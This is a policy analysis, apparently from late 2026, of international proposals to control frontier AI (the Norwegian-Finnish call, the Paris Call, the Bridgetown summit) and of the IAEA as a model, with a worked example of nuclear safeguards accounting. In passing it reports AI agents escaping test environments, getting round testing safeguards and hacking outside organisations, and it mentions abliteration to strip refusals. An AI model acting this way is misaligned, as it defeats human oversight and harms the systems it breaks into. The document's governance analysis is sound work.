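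The problem they raise about evidence is harder to fix. The Panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on developers' figures for its account of what AI can do. It had little choice, because the companies hold so much of the evidence. The Panel was better placed for its September brief because it could also use an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, though it could not have ordered that investigation.

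### Whether the UN is looking in the right place

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues that the UN has worked almost entirely on the "demand side" of AI. It studies how the technology affects jobs, rights and development, and publishes ethical guidance for those who use it. Accascina writes that there is "no meaningful U.N. presence at all" where companies build, test and release frontier models.

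The record largely supports this. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. That year, the UN's human rights office called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. The projects that Guterres announced in Geneva concern children, electricity and training. These problems affect many more people today than a runaway agent does, but the UN would not learn from any of this work that a company was about to release a model it could not control.

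Governments have acted to control the supply of AI without the UN. In June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. Accascina writes that before it ended, the US government let about a hundred American institutions use the most capable model again. People in every other country had to wait, and their governments had no part in the decision.

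As a modest remedy, Accascina proposes that the UN form a small evaluation unit out of bodies it already has, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite developers to give it the same voluntary access they give the British and American testing institutes. Other countries would no longer depend on two governments for assurance about a model's safety. The unit would need no treaty, but a company could end its access at any time. The unit would also have to persuade developers that an organisation with 193 member states could keep an unreleased model secret, which may be the greater difficulty.

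Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that an inspectorate would first need legitimacy. If British or American testers declared a Chinese model dangerous, Beijing would probably suspect a commercial motive, and many developing countries might agree. The Panel's members come from every region, and 117 governments voted for them. Oweke thinks no equivalent institution has the Panel's combination of scope, representation and standing. Such a body could help define capability thresholds that governments with little trust in each other might accept, and an inspectorate could later apply them.

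The reply works as an argument about sequence, but it has two weak points. First, the Panel has the least legitimacy in the country where it would matter most. The United States has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and it voted against the Panel. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI, according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections*. Second, governments may have found the Panel easy to support because it cannot make them or their companies do anything. It is unclear how many of the 117 that voted for it would have supported a body that could delay an AI release.

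### The choice of a successor to Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and as of early December no candidate to replace him had won the Security Council's backing. The Council recommends a candidate, whom any permanent member can veto, and the General Assembly appoints the new Secretary-General.

Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* gives the results of the Council's tenth straw poll. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led with eleven votes in favour and four against, but two of the votes against came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, one of them from a permanent member.

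Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, has the most direct experience of inspections of the candidates for Secretary-General. Seven Security Council members supported him and eight opposed him, including three with a veto. If the deadlock lasts into January, some diplomats expect a UN under-secretary-general to act as caretaker. The second Dialogue and the review of the Panel's future are both due in 2027.

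## The 2026 calls from Norway and Finland, Paris and Bridgetown

Three calls for control of AI came out within nine weeks in autumn 2026. On 21 September, Norway and Finland asked UN members to explore an international institution for frontier models. On 9 November, France gathered support from governments and companies for a declaration in which developers promise to build shutdown mechanisms. On 23 November, in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risk within a year. None of the three is legally binding or creates a supervisory body.

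### The Norwegian-Finnish call, sentence by sentence

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text Stubb published is less than a page long. After a sentence on AI's benefits, the leaders say they are alarmed because capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world computer systems without permission.

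They do not name a company. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* connects the sentence with OpenAI's July disclosure that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. Incidents at three companies suggest that the industry's ordinary precautions are inadequate, not just that one company was careless.

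The leaders also cite warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, but they do not ask anyone to slow down. Three of those executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, had called for slower development earlier that month.

The leaders then write that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." They don't say who must ensure this, whereas China's 2023 initiative at least told developers to ensure human control. The word "remain" is also optimistic, because four sentences earlier the leaders described systems that had temporarily escaped their developers' control. They add that people must develop and use AI in line with international law. That matters for armies and police forces, but international law contains very little about how a company may train a model.

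The leaders go on to make requests of companies, governments and UN members.

The leaders say companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. "Mandatory" is an odd word here, because a parliament can require testing but a company can only set itself a rule that it can later change. The leaders also do not say who decides whether an evaluator is qualified or has enough access.

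A more serious problem with this request is that testing before release could not have prevented the OpenAI accident, because the company was still training and testing its agents when they broke out. Preventing it would have required rules on how securely developers must isolate models they are still working on. The leaders cite the July incidents as their reason to act, but their main demand on companies concerns a later stage.

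Under the call, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". This access is the call's main offer to poorer countries.

### "Set standards, enable verification, and convene states"

The request to UN members has attracted the most attention. The leaders want them to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Because members are asked only to explore creating the institution, a government could say it had done its part after little more than attending discussions.

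Setting standards would mean writing common rules, such as which tests developers should run to measure a model's hacking ability and how they should isolate the model during those tests. The leaders do not say whether these rules would be binding.

"Enable verification" is weaker than "verify", because an institution could enable verification without sending its own people to check. It might only publish test methods, train national testers or certify private auditors. Støre seems to have the stronger version in mind, because he compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. But that comparison is not in the text the other governments signed.

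Convening states would take several steps. Suppose governments agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can copy itself onto outside servers without human help, and a developer's own tests show that its newest model can do this. The developer would tell its national testing institute, which would repeat the test and inform the international institution. The international institution would then invite ministers to meet. But nothing in the call obliges the developer to tell anyone, and measuring the capability reliably is a hard technical problem. The leaders also do not describe what the ministers could do once they had met. They might ask the developer to pause, or only issue a statement.

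Even a meeting without powers could be useful, because it would give governments time to strengthen their own networks before the model was released or stolen. But the meeting would always come after the developer had built the model.

Some press reports made the proposal sound firmer than it is. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, on the Swiss financial site cash.ch, describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) more accurately reports that the call does not establish an agency, specify thresholds or create a compulsory testing regime. The call also contains no budget or deadline.

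The vagueness probably helped attract signatures. Kenya and South Africa, which had joined China's WAICO in July, could sign alongside Germany and Canada because nobody had to choose between rival designs. Some signatories have their own ideas. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

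Støre and Stubb held a follow-up meeting online on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, and experts from interested states are to study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's Romanian report *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal. He suggested that willing countries begin with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as international aviation does, The Independent Singapore reports in *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

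Wong's pilot could start without a treaty or a threshold, and it would give governments some of the facts they need to choose thresholds later. But it would depend on companies being candid, and they could easily keep quiet about a near miss inside a laboratory.

### What governments and companies promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron held his meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, with about 50 participants, many of them by video. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The French presidency said the resulting Paris Call was the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. This slightly overstates the call's novelty, because companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to set risk thresholds,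 though in a document separate from the governments' declaration.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text. The signatories call all of it a commitment, but some promises are considerably stronger than others.

| Subject | Who promises | The promise | The qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, researchers, developers | A common framework, with findings in a standard format and a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
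| Outside testers | Developers | Support for evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Interruption | Developers | "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Incident alerts | Governments, researchers, developers | Recognition that sharing timely information is valuable | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
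| Liability | Governments | Recognition that the law should clarify who answers for large-scale damage | No rule proposed |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Secure and confidential channels for raising concerns | Concerns about "systemic risks on reasonable grounds" |

The Paris Call's promise on interruption goes furthest on human control. In it, the companies themselves promise operator control, and the promise covers training and internal use, when the July incidents happened. On this point the Paris Call is better targeted than the Norwegian-Finnish one.

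A developer can shut down only the copies it runs, so the promise does not cover an open-weight model on somebody else's computer or a model that has copied itself elsewhere. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Hugging Face, publish or host open-weight models. For these models, the developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which edits a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

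The other gap is that no signatory promised to use the switch, and the text sets no level of danger at which a developer must pause a model. At Seoul, each company had promised to set its own threshold and stop if it could not reduce the risk, but none had to build a means of interrupting a running system. The Paris signatories mention the Seoul commitments approvingly but do not link the switch to the promise to stop. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, criticised the declaration for lacking effective means of enforcement, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits.

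One sentence in the Paris text sounds much stricter than the rest. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation by third parties. This is developer review backed by a regulator. But where a country has no such standards, the signatories have nothing to comply with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the American government did not sign. The sentence's effect on them will depend on American law, or on the law of the countries where they sell.

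The promises on evaluation could have a quicker effect. Each company describes its tests in its own way, so a government that buys AI cannot easily compare two models. A standard format would help, as long as companies do not classify the most worrying results as sensitive. The signatories also want to rely on the existing network of testing institutes, which has already developed guidance that the repository could use.

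The promise to whistleblowers may prove the most useful to an outside supervisor. An engineer who knows that a company hid a test result can give a regulator information that is missing from a published summary. Governments can open a channel for such reports without the company's cooperation, although they would have to change the law in places to protect people who use it.

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa. He did not object to the declaration's content, but said that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because it had not worked before. Several companies failed to keep the promises they made in Seoul and faced no consequences, which supports his argument. The French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, according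 to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The copies that governments published also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the matters that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves the word out, possibly because the text was still changing when Canada posted it. Neither version's commitments include verification, apart from the clauses on independent evaluation.

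### Who signed, and who is missing

Both calls stayed open for new endorsements, and the published counts depend on the date.

| Date in 2026 | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | – |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | – |
| 28 October | About 30 countries and the Commission | – |
| 9 November | – | 6 countries, 10 companies |
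| 10 November | – | 9 countries, 9 companies |
| Late November | 32 countries and the Commission | 17 or 18 countries, 10 or 11 companies |

The Norwegian-Finnish call had 22 names at launch because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the count for the next day. According to Headtopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, gave the late November figures of 32 states for the Norwegian-Finnish call and 17 states and 10 developers for the Paris one. Macron said at about the same time that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed in Paris.

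Neither the United States nor China signed either text. The day after the Norwegian-Finnish launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected global control of AI, although his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined Macron's meeting in November. Mesazhi's Albanian-language report *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* notes that Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were not among the first signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call either.

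France, Britain and Japan did sign the Paris text. Britain and Japan run two of the more active public testing institutes, and the text gives such institutes a role but doesn't mention a new institution. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be prominent when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

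France's list of participants included no official EU representative, and a German news report, dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, asked whether Macron was bypassing the EU. The omission is awkward because the EU makes the most detailed binding AI rules that apply in France.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call. Google and Meta did not, and the published lists include neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. Canada's list on 9 November included Sakana AI of Tokyo, but the Dutch list a day later did not.

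### Macron's condition for market access

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks on Global AI Safety Framework*. This is the only suggestion in the three initiatives that would penalize refusing to take part.

A market condition is attractive because it applies to foreign companies whatever their own governments think. To keep selling in France, Google could accept French principles without Washington's permission. If enough large markets set the same condition, complying everywhere would be cheaper for most developers than building a separate product for each market.

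But customs officers and regulators need specific requirements to check. "Support the evaluation of models where appropriate" is too loose to justify banning a product, so somebody would first have to turn the principles into tests. France also cannot close the European single market on its own and would need the EU, which was not on his list.

Under a market condition, a regulator could ask a seller to show how it had isolated a model during training, and refuse entry if the answer was poor. The condition would also fail to constrain a developer that kept its strongest system for its own research instead of selling it. Open-weight models would be hard to keep out of a market, since anyone can copy them across a border without the developer's help.

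### Bridgetown and the case for small states

The UN and Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the aim was to find where cooperation could make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model". The summit was not a negotiation. He traced it to the incidents in which models had hacked websites and to the speeches in the General Assembly, where 135 countries mentioned AI in September 2026, up from about 50 the year before and three in 2017.

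At the end of the summit, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. According to Headtopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, Guterres said it should include all countries, be based on principles, be backed by "independent and credible oversight" and be ready within a year. The Norwegian-Finnish call sets no deadline.

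Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions, and would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, it should bring together safety tests, standards and transparency, with independent checks of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. In his opening speech, Guterres spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, so that one country could understand another's findings (summarised in WAM, 2026).

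These aims are hard to reconcile, because credible oversight requires the legal power to find out what a company is doing and to act on it. A framework without legal force could only recommend such oversight to each country. A government that wanted independent checks would still have to pass its own law, and a country without a frontier developer would have few companies within its reach.

The hosts' text is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung found no sign of commitments from the United States or China. It is also unclear which governments have formally backed the appeal. Guterres's term is about to end, so he can only recommend the framework to his successor.

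#### The gap in capacity

Much of the summit's case for action was that poorer countries can do little about AI today. Gill cited the World Development Report 2026, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. High-income countries outnumber low-income ones, but by far less than eighty to one. If an AI agent attacks a hospital's computers in a country without a team, the hospital may have nobody to call, and the attack may never appear in a shared record of incidents.

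The ability to test AI is similarly uneven. According to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*, Guterres said many countries lack the expertise and money to assess AI systems at all. Most would have to rely on tests done in London or Washington, which may not cover what a buyer elsewhere needs to know. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria who sits on the UN's scientific panel, said models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung.

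Local testers could find such faults with a released model and an ordinary internet connection, without knowing the developer's secrets. Guterres's network of 27 centres in five regions could do a good deal of this work if it had the money. But even a well-funded institute in Nairobi would need the developer to give it access before it could check an unreleased frontier model.

The plan is weakest on funding. Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to start with pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's text names no donors. Participants also discussed letting countries in a region share the specialised chips that run AI, but this is only an idea so far.

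#### Mottley's two questions

Mottley told the summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an off switch for the AI it buys. She argued that buyers should be able to stop a system at any moment, and that sellers should have to accept this as a condition of purchase.

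Mottley's off switch would let the customer shut a model down, which neither the Norwegian-Finnish call nor the Paris Call demands. The Paris companies promised that they themselves would be able to shut their models down. If a ministry in Bridgetown ran its tax system on a foreign model without such a switch, it would have to ask a company in California to stop the model. For the switch to be useful, the ministry would also need staff and a manual procedure for collecting taxes without the model.

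It would not help the bank, because Barbados has no purchase contract covering an agent that attacks from abroad. For such attacks, Mottley needs a rule on cross-border liability. The governments in Paris recognised that need but did not propose a rule. A Barbadian court could order a foreign company to pay, but it might have trouble collecting if the company had no assets on the island.

Her switch also faces the problem of bargaining power. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer could decline to sell there. Macron can imagine setting conditions because he speaks for part of a very large market. Small states would have to buy together to set conditions, and the Caribbean governments considering shared chips could start by agreeing on a shared contract.

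Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the summit that AI sometimes moved "faster than the speed of safety" but that its adoption in poorer countries needed to speed up. Gill emphasised that ordinary systems, not only frontier ones, can do harm when people deploy them without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions. For most countries this is the more immediate problem, and an institution built around frontier thresholds would do little about it.

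### The red lines call and the scientists' letter

The campaigners' *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) had made a much firmer request a year earlier. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. A red line is a prohibition, so a company that crosses one should face a penalty, whereas a model that crosses a threshold in the Norwegian-Finnish call triggers a meeting of states.

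The red lines call addresses three of the points that the leaders left open in September 2026: it sets a deadline, calls for enforcement, and would hold every advanced developer to the same limits. But its short text does not list the red lines themselves. It names dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, unemployment and human rights violations, which would need very different rules. It is fairly easy to picture a ban on helping someone make a pathogen, but much harder to draw a verifiable line against mass unemployment, which no single model causes.

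In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, no such agreement exists. The Norwegian-Finnish call came closest to starting one, but it asked only for exploration. The campaigners' timetable was probably never realistic for a treaty with penalties, though it gave governments a date that others could hold them to. Scientists kept up the pressure, and about 400 published a letter in October.

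### Whether existing law would work faster

The German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thinks the leaders have misidentified the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a news agency that politicians were losing control of companies, which was different from losing control of a technology. According to cash.ch, he warned that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expected the reckless behaviour to stop quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

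He is right about the speed of treaties, and there is evidence that governments can act fast when they want to. The US export-control directive of June 2026 made Anthropic disable two models worldwide, without international negotiation. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks, report incidents and keep them secure.

His argument is weakest on the incidents that set off the debate. Huijts finds in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the AI Act generally leaves out internal research models and testing before a product reaches the market. The agents that broke out in July were in training and testing, so they may have fallen outside it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, also does little when the model is internal and not part of the platform's service. In *KI-trusselen må møtes med samarbeid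 og konkurranse* (2026), the Norwegian commentator Mathias Hauglid compares relying on the AI Act against an AI catastrophe to expecting the rules for New Year's fireworks to prevent nuclear accidents.

Hacking laws look more promising, since the agents entered other organisations' computers without permission. But such laws usually punish people who intend to break in, and the UN's scientific panel found that no human had directed the agents' individual steps. A prosecutor might still have a case if managers had knowingly let a dangerous test continue. A civil claim for negligence would probably be easier, because the victim would need to show only that the developer had been careless, and Hugging Face would know which developer to sue.

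Existing law can be slow too. EU amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed some of the AI Act's safety requirements. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) cites a Norwegian government paper that attributes the delay to technical standards, guidance and national supervision taking longer than expected. The postponement shows that a law that has been passed may still lack the standards and staff needed to enforce it. It does not refute Spielkamp, because it seems to concern protections for people such as workers more than the rules for frontier models.

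The quickest remedy may lie between his position and the leaders'. A parliament could extend an existing law to models that a company uses only internally, and require the company to report when one escapes. That would take months or a couple of years. It would be useful immediately, whatever happened in the UN negotiations, and would create the national powers that any international inspector would later need.

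But it would bind only companies within that parliament's jurisdiction. The EU can set terms for what developers sell in Europe, but it has much less control over an experiment in an American or Chinese data centre. Spielkamp counts on the American government to prosecute its leading companies, so his approach depends on Washington almost as much as a treaty would.

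## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model

Støre compared the institution he wanted to the IAEA, repeating an idea that OpenAI's founders had published three years earlier. The IAEA is weaker than the comparison suggests. It took four decades to acquire its present inspection powers, it mainly checks countries without nuclear weapons, and for most of 2026 it had almost no access to Iran's nuclear sites.

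### What OpenAI proposed in 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

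"Governance of superintelligence", which OpenAI published in May 2023, said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set how securely they had to keep it. Tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable. Companies would start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow with their own rules. The authority would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave questions such as what an AI may say to national governments.

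The founders also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, an agreement the new organisation would back. They wanted no licences or audits for models below a "significant capability threshold", but did not say where that threshold should be. They likened the risks of the systems then in use to those of other internet technologies. The exemption would protect small companies and open-source projects, and it would also cover everything OpenAI was selling at the time.

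The authority OpenAI proposed would have more power than the IAEA. Under the nuclear rules, a country may enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as it declares the material and keeps it in peaceful use. The IAEA checks the declaration but cannot tell the country to enrich less, and its reactor safety standards are mostly advisory. A leader who calls for an "IAEA for AI" that could hold back a dangerous model is therefore asking for a body with powers the IAEA lacks.

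### The bargain, and how long it took

The first plan for international control of nuclear technology was much more radical than the IAEA. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946, nations would hand over the technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One explanation in those works for the plan's failure is that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent.

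President Eisenhower proposed a milder bargain in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology and would let inspectors check that they were not using it for weapons. The help is still a large part of the agency's work. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, opened the annual conference in September 2026 by speaking about cancer treatment in Africa and training for countries that want nuclear power, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). Many members have no nuclear industry to inspect, and this work gives them a reason to belong.

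The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended the bargain in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the agency uses to check whether material has been diverted to weapons. In return, these states got a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate on disarmament, but the treaty does not require them to accept inspections.

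| Year | Step | Years since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan | 1 |
| 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an agency | 8 |
| 1957 | The IAEA's Statute takes effect; inspectors check only the projects and material that states place under safeguards | 12 |
| 1970 | The NPT takes effect and extends safeguards to all nuclear material in member states without the bomb | 25 |
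| 1977 | Advisers put numbers on what inspectors should be able to detect | 32 |
| 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme | 46 |
| 1997 | The agency's Board approves wider access, in the Additional Protocol | 52 |

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but checks of what it declared did not reveal its large covert weapons programme. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts that inspectors learned of the programme after the Gulf War of 1991, and that part of it had been close to the research sites they were visiting. In 1992, they found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

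The response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets the agency visit places a state has not declared as nuclear sites, take environmental samples, and ask about work that involves no nuclear material, such as building centrifuges. But each state has to agree to it separately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the Security Council made demands of Iran between 2006 and 2010, including that it ratify its protocol, and Iran ignored most of them.

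An AI agency would not necessarily need 52 years, because its founders could copy the 1997 rules from the start. Governments took only six years to agree to the last step, wider access for inspectors, after discovering that Iraq had deceived them while under inspection. But for AI, they would have to agree to visits to undeclared data centres before anything similar had happened.

### A worked example of nuclear accounting

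Much of an inspector's work is bookkeeping. At the end of each period the plant measures its stock, and the inspectors check the result against the records:

*unaccounted material = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock*

A plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg, ship 7,950 kg and end with 530 kg. Its accounts would then be 20 kg short (500 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 530 = 20).

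The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", which it defines as roughly the amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", after allowing for losses in manufacture. The missing 20 kg would therefore be enough for two bombs.

But nobody can measure the plutonium exactly. Much of it is dissolved in acid behind thick shielding, and some sticks to the pipes. If the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the uncertainty on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 20 kg is well within that range, so the operator may be honest.

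Inspectors can reliably detect only thefts much larger than the typical error. Suppose that the error has a standard deviation of 80 kg. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty at a plant where nothing has been stolen, inspectors should raise the alarm only when more than about 132 kg (1.645 × 80) appears to be missing. A thief would then have to take about 263 kg (3.29 × 80), enough plutonium for more than 30 bombs, to set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time.

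Inspectors can narrow the gap by balancing the plant's accounts more often. In one month the plant handles about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. But a thief could still take 3 kg a month, and an instrument that always reads slightly high produces errors that add up over the year. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and surprise visits.

The numbers that guide the agency's inspections are partly conventions. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis. Inspectors had already worked for years without agreed targets. This is mildly encouraging for AI because it suggests governments can start with rough thresholds and improve them later.

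### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to remedy the breach. It must also report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can take these last steps one after another or all at once, according to *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*.

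The Board itself can penalize a state by cutting off technical help, asking for the return of equipment or suspending the state's rights as a member. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country.

The procedure has worked, though slowly. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation, and the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work. When Iran refused, the Council passed a series of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and gave inspectors more information in exchange for relief from the sanctions. Russia and China had voted for the sanctions, and this agreement among the permanent members probably mattered more than anything in the Statute, because without it the Council could not have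 acted on the inspectors' findings.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found that Iran was breaking its obligations, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. At the end of the month the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

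The agency's November 2026 report, printed in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. Grossi told the Board that week that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025).

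A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the inspectors had to leave again. According to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*, Grossi said on 14 September that they had carried out only one check on the ground in Iran in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant in June. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they visited Bushehr again later in September, but no other site. In November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. It still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this failure of verification does not prove that Iran has diverted anything.

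The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. The agency's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Seventeen months later the agency could no longer give a current total. It believed that more than 200 kg was still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

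The Board was also slow. Its members put off reporting Iran to the Security Council several times to give the country a chance to cooperate, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding Iran in non-compliance, they voted to report it by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the vote "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

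Iran argued that the bombing had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". Its deputy foreign minister said in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, that inspectors could not return to them until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. The danger to inspectors was real, but Iran has also refused to update its reports on its nuclear material, which it could do without a visit.

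Waiting worked better in Syria, where the new government cooperated and the agency closed its questions about nuclear activity under the Assad regime. But this required a change of government, which an inspectorate cannot bring about.

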